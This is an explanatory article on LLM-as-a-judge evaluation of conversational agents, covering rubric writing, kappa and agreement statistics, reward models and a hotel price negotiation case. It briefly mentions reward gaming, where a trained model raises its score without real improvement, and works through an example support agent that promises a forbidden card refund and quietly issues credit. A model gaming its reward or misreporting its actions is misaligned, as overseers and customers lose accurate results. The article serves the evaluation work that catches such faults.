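# Using a language model to judge dialogue quality: writing the rubric, keeping scores consistent and updating the prompt

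## What a language model judge is and what it replaces

A language model judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a dialogue between another system and its user and scores it against written criteria. Developers of chatbots and other conversational agents use judges to find out how well an agent speaks to people, whether it follows its rules and whether it gets anything done. The technique is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". It does work previously done by human raters and by older formulas that compare texts word by word. In training, it can also replace a reward model, a separate model that outputs only a number.

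The judge receives a single block of text, the judge prompt, which contains the instructions, the rubric, the dialogue and the output format. The rubric lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. The judge scores each criterion separately.

Suppose a parcel company runs a support agent, and one of the company's rules is that the agent must get the delivery postcode before it changes an order. A customer writes that she will be away on Thursday and asks for her parcel to come on Friday. The agent replies that Friday is fine, that it has changed the date and that it hopes she enjoys her trip. She thanks it. The rubric contains this criterion:

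> Postcode check. Pass: the agent asks for the postcode and receives it before changing a delivery. Fail: the agent changes a delivery without the postcode.

A working judge returns "fail", usually with a sentence explaining that the agent changed the date in its first reply and never asked for the postcode. This criterion is compliance, or whether the agent keeps to its rules. The same dialogue would probably do well on style (how the agent speaks), since the agent was friendly and brief. It would also do well on progress (whether the agent moves the task towards its goal), because the customer got her Friday delivery. A single overall mark, such as 7 out of 10, would not show that the agent had broken a rule.

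### One dialogue or two, one turn or all of them

The parcel example uses pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one dialogue or reply on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two and picks the better one or declares a tie. If a second agent had answered the same customer by asking for her postcode, a pairwise judge with the same criterion should choose the second agent. But a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either agent was acceptable, because the judge can pick a winner even when both agents break the rule.

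*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both formats. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten agents make 45 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to drift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In their data, when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave a clear winner in both formats, it gave the same winner at least 95% of the time. Pointwise judging is the natural choice for a team that wants to know how often its one agent breaks a rule, because there is no other agent to compare it with.

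A judge can score a single turn, which is one message by one speaker, or the dialogue as a whole. Scoring each turn shows where the conversation went wrong. Some criteria, such as progress, make sense only over the whole dialogue, because a reply that looks useful may not move the conversation forward.

Even a judge that scores one turn generally needs the earlier ones, for example to check whether the agent had already obtained the user's postcode. When Zheng and colleagues split two-turn conversations into separate prompts, the judge had trouble locating the assistant's previous answer and sometimes based its verdict on the wrong text. Putting both of the full conversations being compared into one prompt, and instructing the judge to focus on the second question, greatly reduced the problem.

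### Word overlap and human raters

Before language model judges, the quick way to score generated text was to count the words it shared with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, work like this. They suit dialogue badly because a good reply can take many forms. If the reference reply in the parcel case is "Could you tell me your postcode first?", then "Sure, what postcode is it going to?" asks for the same thing but shares only one word with it, while "Could you tell me your name first?" shares six of the reference's seven words but breaks the rule.

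Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, tested metrics on dialogue replies that people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. They measured how closely each metric's ranking of the replies followed the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-L averaged 0.24 and BLEU-4 averaged 0.26. Their GPT-4 judge averaged 0.59, which is far better but still leaves plenty of disagreement. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found that BLEU is still the most frequent automatic metric in research on dialogue generation. They attribute this partly to old datasets that supply a single reference answer.

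Human raters can recognise a good reply in any wording, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. A team that changes its agent every week would need new ratings after each change.

### Where the method came from and how far it has spread

Two papers from the first half of 2023 shaped the practice. The first was *G-Eval*, published by Microsoft in March. Its prompt describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The model uses these to write a list of evaluation steps. It then receives a prompt that also includes those steps and the text to be judged, and fills in a score as if on a form.

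Liu and colleagues noticed that models nearly always return whole numbers and that one number, often 3, tends to dominate. So they weighted each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the weighted score is 3.6. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities, so they were estimated by sampling each answer 20 times and counting how often each score appeared. The steps the model wrote for itself seem to have mattered less than one might expect. On news summaries, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

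In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic comparison of such judges with human preferences. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

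That result, which many people have since cited to justify replacing raters, is narrower than it sounds. The figures leave out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people in 66% of cases, and people agreed with each other in 63% to 67%. Agreement also rose with the performance gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The votes were for the better answer overall, and Zheng and colleagues point out that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure. Their result therefore gives little direct support to a judge that scores a narrow criterion such as the postcode check.

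Even so, researchers adopted language model judges quickly. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences and found that the share using a judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In 2025, 43% used human evaluation. Over the whole period, only 37% of the papers that used a judge reported checking it against human judgments.

Companies appear to rely on human raters more than researchers do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about how they evaluate agents already in use or in pilot. Of the 31 who answered that question, 74% named human checks and 52% named a model judge. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, reports similar figures in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey. Among organisations that evaluate their agents, 59.8% use human review and 53.3% use model judges.

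### The main alternative: a reward model

Teams that want a score for training an agent, and not only for inspecting it, have often built a reward model. They start from preference data: pairs of replies to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. They then train a model to give any single reply a numerical score, so that the marked replies tend to score higher than the rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

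$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of reply A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that a person would prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

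Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. The rubric of a pointwise judge, by contrast, defines a pass. The preference data also have weaknesses. Reasonable people disagree about which reply is better, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model trained on those labels learns to favour such answers too.

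Reinforcement learning uses the score to train the language model. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and the developers used these comparisons to train a reward model. In the last stage, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

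A judge can also choose the replies that another model is trained on. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tuned a judge on 4,000 human-scored replies. Over ten rounds, they sampled 200 replies to each prompt and trained their model on the one the judge scored highest. With 9,000 human-labelled examples in all, their model averaged 8.22, close to the 8.25 of Llama 3 Instruct, a Meta model trained with millions of human annotations, though the grader was itself a model, GPT-4o.

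Training a model against either a language model judge or a reward model invites reward gaming, in which the trained model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. *G-Eval* (Liu et al.) warned of this. The practical difference between the two scorers is that a judge's standard is text its owner can read and edit, whereas a reward model's standard is implicit in its training data.

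### Consistency, validity and kappa

A judge's scores need to be consistent, meaning that the same input gets the same score each time, and valid, meaning that the score matches what informed people would conclude from the same dialogue. A judge can be consistent without being valid. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its choices would not depend on the quality of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but had a marked tendency to favour an answer for its position in the prompt.

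Measuring validity requires human labels and a statistic for comparing them with the judge's. Raw agreement, the share of dialogues on which judge and human give the same verdict, is badly misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people have labelled 100 of the parcel company's dialogues and found 90 compliant and 10 in violation. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the violations.

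Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human gave verdicts independently, each at their own overall pass rate. Here the human passes 90% of dialogues and the judge passes 100%, so they would agree on a pass 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 of the time and on a fail 0.1 × 0 = 0 of the time. So p_e is 0.90, the same as p_o, and kappa is 0. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 violations and wrongly fails 5 of the 90 compliant dialogues raises raw agreement only to 93%, but it raises kappa to about 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

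Correcting for chance also lowers published agreement figures. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and the kappa appears to include them.

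Kappa can also mislead when violations are rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the compliant items, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. They argue that the first is better at telling violations from compliant cases, but the second has higher raw agreement (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from their counts). Anyone who reports kappa for a compliance criterion should therefore also report the share of violations caught.

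Agreement on single criteria can also differ widely from the overall figure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports on three judges that scored chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, on seven criteria such as whether the reply validated a delusion. The judges' overall kappas against the consensus of human raters were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, while those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

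## Writing a rubric for style, compliance and progress

Suppose an airline runs a support agent that can look up bookings and issue refunds. A passenger writes that his mother is in hospital, so he can't fly on Saturday and would like his money back. The agent answers "Great news, I can help with that!" and finds his booking, a non-refundable ticket bought three weeks earlier for €240. The airline gives only travel credit for such tickets. The agent tells him that the money will be on his card within five days, then issues a €240 travel credit without telling him. He thanks the agent and leaves.

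If a judge is given these messages and asked "Was the agent helpful?", it will probably answer yes. The agent was quick and friendly, and the passenger left satisfied, although he will find out next week that no money is coming.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether people's impressions of a conversation show if it succeeded. It used retail and airline support tasks whose outcomes a program can mostly verify, and three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. Ratings of helpfulness were no more informative.

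Language model judges that received only the conversation had much the same problem. Of the dialogues that one such judge rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all dialogues. A second judge also received the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls (its commands to the booking system), and its rubric put policy and task resolution first. Only 20.0% of the dialogues it approved had failed. The two judges differed in both rubric and evidence, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The airline needs both the rubric and the extra evidence. A judge that doesn't receive the tool calls can't detect the €240 credit, however the rubric is worded.

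### Collecting failures and turning them into criteria

A rubric should start from failures in real dialogues. *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)* (Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, 2026) describes how eBay did this for its shopping assistant. The company had been using a single 1–5 score, called "Resolution", for how well a reply met the user's request. Long, polished replies sometimes scored higher than accurate ones, and a friendly answer to "hey there!" could score low because it completed no task. The team drafted new criteria from common failures and user goals, tried them on varied examples, and had experts settle ambiguities. They repeated this until the definitions were stable enough for people and the judge to score consistently.

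For the airline, this means that someone reads a batch of refund chats and writes down in plain words what went wrong in each. The chat above would produce three notes:

- The agent answered bad news cheerfully.
- It promised a card refund that the ticket doesn't allow.
- It issued a credit without offering it or telling the passenger.

These are failures of style, compliance and progress respectively.

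Each note then has to describe something observable, so that two people with the transcript and tool calls could point to the words or action that settles the verdict. "The agent promised a card refund" meets this standard, but "The agent was honest about the refund" doesn't, because people could disagree about the agent's intentions.

The criterion must also specify how to score an agent that does only part of what is required. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with human experts on individual rubric items. The judges agreed with the experts on 89–98% of the items the experts marked as violated, but on only 22–49% of those the experts marked as satisfied, probably because the judges and experts treated partial fulfilment differently.

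The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that an item with several requirements passes only if the reply meets all of them, but that a list beginning with "such as" only gives examples, which the reply need not all include. Splitting the item is often simpler. If an agent must state both the amount of a refund and the date it will arrive, two separate criteria will show which one the agent left out.

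### What code should check

Code can check some criteria without a judge. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, first runs code to catch failures that can be detected with certainty and little compute. The judge handles only the cases that pass. In the refund chat, code can read the ticket type, the time of booking and the kind of refund the agent issued. It can't reliably determine whether the agent promised a card refund, since "you'll have it back by Friday" may be such a promise. The judge should decide whether it is, with the ticket type already filled in.

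How much of the rubric can be checked by code depends on what the code can read. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model try to match 75 criteria for summaries, medical conversations and chat to four simple checkers, which looked for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with a source. The model matched none of the criteria to a checker. But those checkers read only text. An airline also has booking records and a log of tool calls, which code can use to check a good part of many compliance rules but very little about style.

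A word count would judge length better than a language model does. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for rubric-based judging and tests it on 100 chatbot conversations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long.

### Choosing the unit

How much of the dialogue the judge scores at once depends on where the evidence is. The agent's response to bad news is in one turn, so the judge scores that turn. A forbidden promise can appear anywhere, and the airline wants to know whether the agent made one at all, so the judge checks the whole dialogue and gives the number of the turn containing the promise. To score progress, the judge also uses the whole dialogue, but split into stages.

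A criterion that applies to one turn also needs a rule for finding that turn. "The first reply after the passenger reports illness, bereavement or another serious misfortune" is enough. Without such a rule, the judge may score the agent's closing message, which could be kind even if that first reply was not.

### Yes/no items, scales and deductions

Yes/no items are the safest default for inspection. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers reports by AI research agents, model judges and people agreed at a macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 on yes/no items, but only 0.53–0.57 on a three-level scale with partial credit. Macro F1 gives each possible verdict equal weight and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Some of the difference is probably because two options leave less room for disagreement than three. Still, people mostly use an undefined middle grade for cases they can't decide.

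Where a scale is necessary, a short one seems better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three ranges and found that people and model judges agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10. Even on a short scale, a single score is only approximate. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge matched the reference label on 87% of yes/no verdicts about factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. A model had written both the conversations and the labels, and there was only one yes/no criterion, so the gap may be due as much to what was being judged as to the scale. A team should still be wary of acting on the difference between a single 3 and a single 4.

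The case for finer ratings is stronger when the scores train another model. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either true/false verdicts or 0–10 ratings on each criterion. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges. Their training method compares eight answers to the same question. With true/false verdicts, if all eight meet the same criteria, they get identical scores and the model has nothing to learn from, whereas ratings can still separate them.

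The ratings were mostly steadier on repeated calls but not consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three larger models, not against people, which weakens this part of the evidence. The result is still consistent with using yes/no questions to find out how often an agent breaks a rule, and ratings to choose between replies that all pass.

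A team can also start from full marks and deduct points for each fault, as in one prompt for judging calls about hotel prices. Deductions work well for a list of things an agent must never do, but poorly for progress, because an agent that does nothing commits few faults. It is better to have the judge list the faults and code subtract the points, because the team can then change a penalty without judging every dialogue again.

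### Style: examples for every level

Words such as "warm" or "professional" leave most of the decision to the judge. Describing the levels of a scale helps, but each scale should cover only one quality. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a customer service benchmark built at ByteDance that scores dialogue quality from 1 to 5. The lowest level combines five faults: incoherence, misunderstanding of the user, lack of empathy, reliance on templates and lack of initiative. A reply that shows full understanding of the user but sounds like a template doesn't clearly fit any level. The judge's scores still followed those of human experts closely on 200 samples (a rank correlation of 0.87), so such a scale can rank replies, but it is much less useful for working out what a developer should fix.

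A house style with clear definitions can apparently be easier to judge than usefulness. At eBay, human raters agreed perfectly on whether a reply's tone fitted the brand, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 1.00, or 0.90 when the judge's labels were included. The human raters agreed far less, at 0.61, on whether the reply had the right substance for the request.

Three levels make sense for the airline. A neutral reply to bad news isn't a fault, but it isn't what the company wants either, and a yes/no item would have to group it with the good replies or the bad ones. Each level gets an example, preferably from a real chat. The good example should be short, so that the judge doesn't score longer replies as more sympathetic.

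### Compliance: the rule, its trigger and its exceptions

A judge model may interpret "polite" reasonably well without a definition, but it can't infer a particular airline's refund policy. A criterion for compliance with that policy therefore has to state the rule in the same wording as the agent's instructions, along with when the rule applies and any exceptions.

The judge should mark a chat "not applicable" when it doesn't meet the rule's trigger, so that the pass rate covers only chats where the rule applies. If 40 of 100 refund chats concern tickets that allow only credit, and the agent promises a card refund in 4 of them, the violation rate is 10%. If the judge marks the other 60 chats as passes, the rate appears to be 4%, and it will fall further whenever more passengers with flexible tickets write in.

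The rubric also needs to state the exceptions to a rule, or the judge would flag agents who apply them correctly. This airline, for example, gives a card refund even on a non-refundable ticket if the passenger cancels within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight.

The airline should not copy the ByteDance benchmark's compliance scale, because a reply's score depends on what the other models wrote. The judge receives the full service policy and checks the workflow, the agent's authority, its wording and its format. To get a 5, a reply must be fully compliant and also the best of those compared. That may be fine for ranking models, but a company can't use it to measure how often its own agent breaks a rule. The benchmark's separate test for business risks is closer to what the airline needs. It gives a yes/no verdict on, for example, whether the agent promised an outcome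 that the company can't guarantee.

### Progress: stages instead of a final result

The refund chat would pass a simple check of the final result, because the ticket allows only credit and the booking system shows a credit for the right amount. The problems occurred earlier in the conversation. Singh and colleagues likewise object that success rates can miss partial failures and breakdowns in the middle of a dialogue. Judging only by the final result can also be too harsh. If the agent explains the options correctly and the passenger leaves to think about them, the task is unfinished, but the agent has done much of its work.

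One remedy is a scale with described levels. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) scores task success from 1, for no meaningful progress, to 5, for a complete procedure that reaches a clear end. Another is to split each dialogue into parts and score them separately. *ToolTurns* uses three parts, an opening request and two follow-ups. A dialogue with two successful parts scores 2/3, and it counts as fully successful only if all three succeed.

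To handle a refund, the agent finds the booking, explains what the ticket allows, gets the passenger's choice, then carries it out and confirms it. The judge answers yes or no for each stage, and the score is the share of stages completed. In the example, the agent completed only the first stage. It never explained that there was a credit, so the passenger had nothing to choose, and it confirmed the wrong thing.

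The rubric has to count some outcomes without a refund as completing the task. If the passenger decides to keep the ticket, or asks for a human and gets one, the agent has done what the passenger chose. A rubric that counted only refunds would reward an agent for breaking the refund rule. Recording the first missed stage also helps, because over several hundred chats it shows where the agent usually gets stuck.

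### Weights

The simplest way to combine criteria is a weighted average. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch use, criterion i has a weight w and a value v between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Weights can be negative, for penalties, and any result below 0 counts as 0. (A rubric made only of penalties starts from 1 instead.)

Suppose the airline gives compliance a weight of 3, progress 2 and style 1. One agent promises and pays a forbidden card refund but does everything else perfectly, so it scores (0 + 2 + 1)/6, or 0.5. Another makes no forbidden promise, but never finds the booking and responds cheerfully to bad news. It scores (3 + 0 + 0)/6, also 0.5. The weighted average therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that costs the airline money from one that wastes the passenger's time.

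A penalty only partly solves this. If a forbidden refund counts −3, and progress and style keep their weights of 2 and 1, the first agent's score drops to (3 − 3)/3, or 0. But the score can't go below 0, so a second serious violation with its own penalty wouldn't lower it.

eBay's judge uses an order of checks instead. Any critical failure, such as a policy violation or an invented fact, makes the reply "Bad", whatever its other merits. If there is none, the judge rates the substance as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent, according to what that type of request needs. For returns and disputes, a reply should show empathy and offer support, and must not blame the user or guarantee an outcome. Only Excellent replies then go through the checks on tone and structure, which can lower them to Acceptable but no further. This seems the better design for the airline if it needs a single label. For finding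 faults it should keep the three scores apart.

### One call or several, and where to put the explanation

The judge can score all the criteria in one call or score each in a separate call. Zhang and colleagues found that using a single call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. Their smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient when it scored everything at once, especially on items in the early and middle parts of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Training with scores from a single call produced the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

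In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score student essays. On one set of essays, each model agreed better with human raters on four of five criteria when each criterion had its own call than when one call covered all five, but the differences were at most about 0.05 on a correlation scale. Separate calls are a sensible starting point, particularly for a weak judge. With a strong judge and a long rubric, a single call may be good enough to justify the saving, if the team has compared both methods on its own dialogues.

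Whether the judge should give its verdict before or after its explanation is less settled. Many judge prompts ask for the explanation first, so that the model reasons before it decides. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the verdict first worked better on balance. It gave the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. This fits their results, since the advantage was largest with Qwen2.5-3B and the differences were generally small with GPT-OSS-20B.

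At eBay, step-by-step reasoning worked best for judging substance, while more constrained prompts worked better for yes/no checks. Han and Kim also found that a published medical grading prompt that puts the explanation first matched doctors' judgments less closely than the plain rubric did, although the two prompts probably differed in other ways too. Putting the verdict before the explanation is therefore a reasonable default for yes/no items.

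The output format should give every criterion the same few fields, so that code can read them. It also needs a verdict for cases where the judge lacks the evidence to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch use "cannot assess" and let the user choose whether such items count as failures or drop out of the score. They also require a short reason with every verdict, but warn that a model's explanation may be a justification after the fact. A turn number is more useful for checking, because a person can go straight to that turn.

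### The finished rubric

With these choices made, "Was the agent helpful?" becomes three criteria:

> **Response to bad news (style).** Score the agent's first reply after the passenger reports illness, bereavement or another serious misfortune. If there is no such report, answer "not applicable".
> *Good:* acknowledges the news briefly, then turns to the request. Example: "I'm sorry to hear about your mother. Let me look at your booking."
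> *Neutral:* turns to the request without acknowledging the news. Example: "Please send me your booking reference."
> *Poor:* is cheerful about the news, doubts it or blames the passenger. Example: "Great news, I can help with that!"
>
> **Card refunds (compliance).** Non-refundable tickets can be exchanged only for travel credit. This rule applies when a passenger asks for money back on a non-refundable ticket, unless the passenger cancels within 24 hours of booking or the airline cancelled the flight. If the rule doesn't apply, answer "not applicable".
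> *Pass:* the agent neither promises nor issues a card refund.
> *Fail:* the agent promises or issues one, even if it later corrects itself.
>
> **Refund stages (progress).** Answer yes or no for each stage. (1) The agent finds the booking. (2) It correctly explains what the ticket allows. (3) The passenger chooses travel credit, a card refund (if the policy allows one), keeping the ticket or speaking to staff. (4) The agent carries out that choice and correctly confirms it.

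For the compliance criterion, the judge's output on the example might be:

```json
{
  "criterion": "card_refunds",
  "verdict": "fail",
  "turn": 4,
  "reason": "The agent promised a card refund on a non-refundable ticket."
}
```

The chat scores Poor on style, Fail on compliance and 1 out of 4 on progress. The rubric includes the words "even if it later corrects itself" so that no one has to decide that case again each time it comes up. The airline could just as well choose the opposite rule.

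### Rubrics that a model writes for each case

A fixed rubric suits a single task such as refunds. A service that handles hundreds of kinds of request may need different criteria for each, and a model can write them. Gao and colleagues did this to train OlaMind, their customer service model. The model writing the rubric receives the service policy and several replies of varying quality from different models. It returns 8 to 16 items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Weights range from 1 to 5 for good behaviour and are −1 or −2 for faults. A judge then uses the rubric to score the new reply from 1 to 5.

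In one example, a user asks an account recovery agent whether deleting an account will affect the shop linked to it. The question is outside the agent's scope, so the item with the highest weight, 5, requires a transfer to another service. A second item, worth −2, forbids a direct answer. But a third, worth 4, requires concrete information, and a fourth, worth −2, forbids a reply that consists only of the transfer. Two of the five sample replies contain only the transfer, so they satisfy the first item but violate the fourth.

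Some penalty items describe the good behaviour instead of the fault, such as "Do not disclose internal decision logic", which has a weight of −1. If code added up the weights of all satisfied items, the agent would lose a point for obeying this one. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge uses the weights as a guide to importance and doesn't add them up. Anyone using such a list in a weighted average would have to reword those items first.

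The generated rubrics helped modestly. When Gao and colleagues left them out of training, OlaMind's overall benchmark score fell from 83.64 to 81.88, and its score for correct tool use fell from 4.11 to 3.90 out of 5. The rubrics supplemented other training rewards for quality, compliance and tool use.

A model that writes a rubric from the request alone tends to include too many criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria, and that randomly deleting a few before training changed accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. Their method instead starts with two replies, one of which a person preferred. A model analyses both replies on the dimensions that matter for the request, quoting the words that support each point, and then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. If a judge using that rubric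 doesn't pick the reply the person preferred, they discard the rubric.

They used the surviving rubrics to train a generator, then tested it with an 8-billion-parameter judge that had no further training. The judge picked the preferred reply 85.8% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Comparison systems built on the same base model reached 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 76.4% with no rubric. In one case, the judge without a rubric chose a long, well-formatted summary that broke off mid-sentence. With the generated rubric, which required a complete summary, the judge chose correctly.

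These tests were all pairwise. A rubric that changes with every case can help choose between two refund replies, but its scores can't be combined into a violation rate, because each chat is judged on different criteria. The airline could still use the method to find criteria for its fixed rubric. It could take pairs of replies that its staff have ranked, have a model explain the differences with quotations, and add the differences that recur once someone has checked them.

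### How much the detail helps

An early test suggested that judges hardly use the detailed wording of a rubric. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave several models increasingly detailed prompts and compared their scores with human ratings on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described every score. Averaged over the six models that received all three prompts, the correlation rose only from 0.34 with the criterion's name to 0.36 with the full rubric. Between those two prompts, Llama 3 8B improved more than most, from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium got worse.

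The criteria in that test were mostly general qualities such as fluency, coherence and completeness. These words are common in training data, so defining them adds little. On a dataset of conversations, giving the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name made no difference. On two datasets of stories, which included less usual criteria such as surprise, the full rubric raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.07. It would probably matter far more for a private refund policy, because the name "card refunds" doesn't convey the policy's terms. The result is therefore weak evidence against writing out a compliance rule, though it is a good reason not to spend long defining "coherent".

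In later tests, examples and context helped more, though not for every model. In the essay study by Huynh and colleagues, adding context and three sample essays raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five criteria. With the same additions, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement stayed the same on one criterion and fell slightly on the other four. More complex criteria tended to lower agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch also found mixed results. Five graded examples raised accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, but in their chatbot test, removing the examples lowered the accuracy of two judges by 0.6 and 2.7 points and raised that of a third by 2.1.

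Clearer wording alone may not make a judge agree more with people. Han and Kim had five judges score the same items, found the clauses on which they disagreed most, and had a model rewrite those clauses. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting model never saw a human label, so it could settle on a meaning for a clause without knowing how the raters had understood it. When judges disagree over a clause in the refund rubric, the airline should take the clause to whoever owns the refund policy before asking a model to reword it.

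## A complete example: judging hotel price negotiations

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, uses language model agents to phone hotels and ask for lower room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) describes the agent's training and includes the judge prompt with confidential details removed. This judge scores single replies during training, so its scores affect what the agent learns to say, whereas the airline's judge inspects finished chats.

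The training method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that combines a reward model, a judge and rules written in code.

### What the agent has to do

For an urgent job, where the hotel's price is far too high, the agent receives a target price and a higher price that is still acceptable. Suppose these are 100 and 120 yuan. If the hotel offers 90, the agent must accept at once. If the hotel offers 110, the agent may try to get 100 if it hasn't yet used its persuasion step; otherwise it accepts 110. If the hotel offers 130, the agent can't accept, but it may keep bargaining or end the call.

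For a less urgent job, the agent receives only a target. The hotel's current price is already good enough, so the agent's instructions are not to push hard after a refusal.

Each call follows a fixed order. The agent states its purpose, explains how a lower price would help the hotel and asks for the lowest price the hotel would accept. It then tries at most twice to persuade the representative before ending the call. It should calm an irritated representative and hang up after four refusals in a row. It must not use internal words such as "target", offer any service other than changing the price, or invent information.

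### Dividing the faults between three scorers

Zeng and colleagues list the faults they wanted to remove through training and the scorer that checks for each. The reward model and the judge together cover the faults that can only be detected by understanding the conversation: poor negotiating tactics, failure to follow the procedure, and confusion over prices, rooms and dates.

Code could get some of these wrong, even when they look as simple as checking whether 130 is more than 120, because the calls involve two kinds of price. The selling price is what guests see, and the take-home price is what the hotel keeps. In one call, the agent asked for a price of 40 yuan and the hotel objected that the price was already 27, which was the take-home price. A rule that only compared the two numbers would have concluded that the hotel was offering less than the agent wanted.

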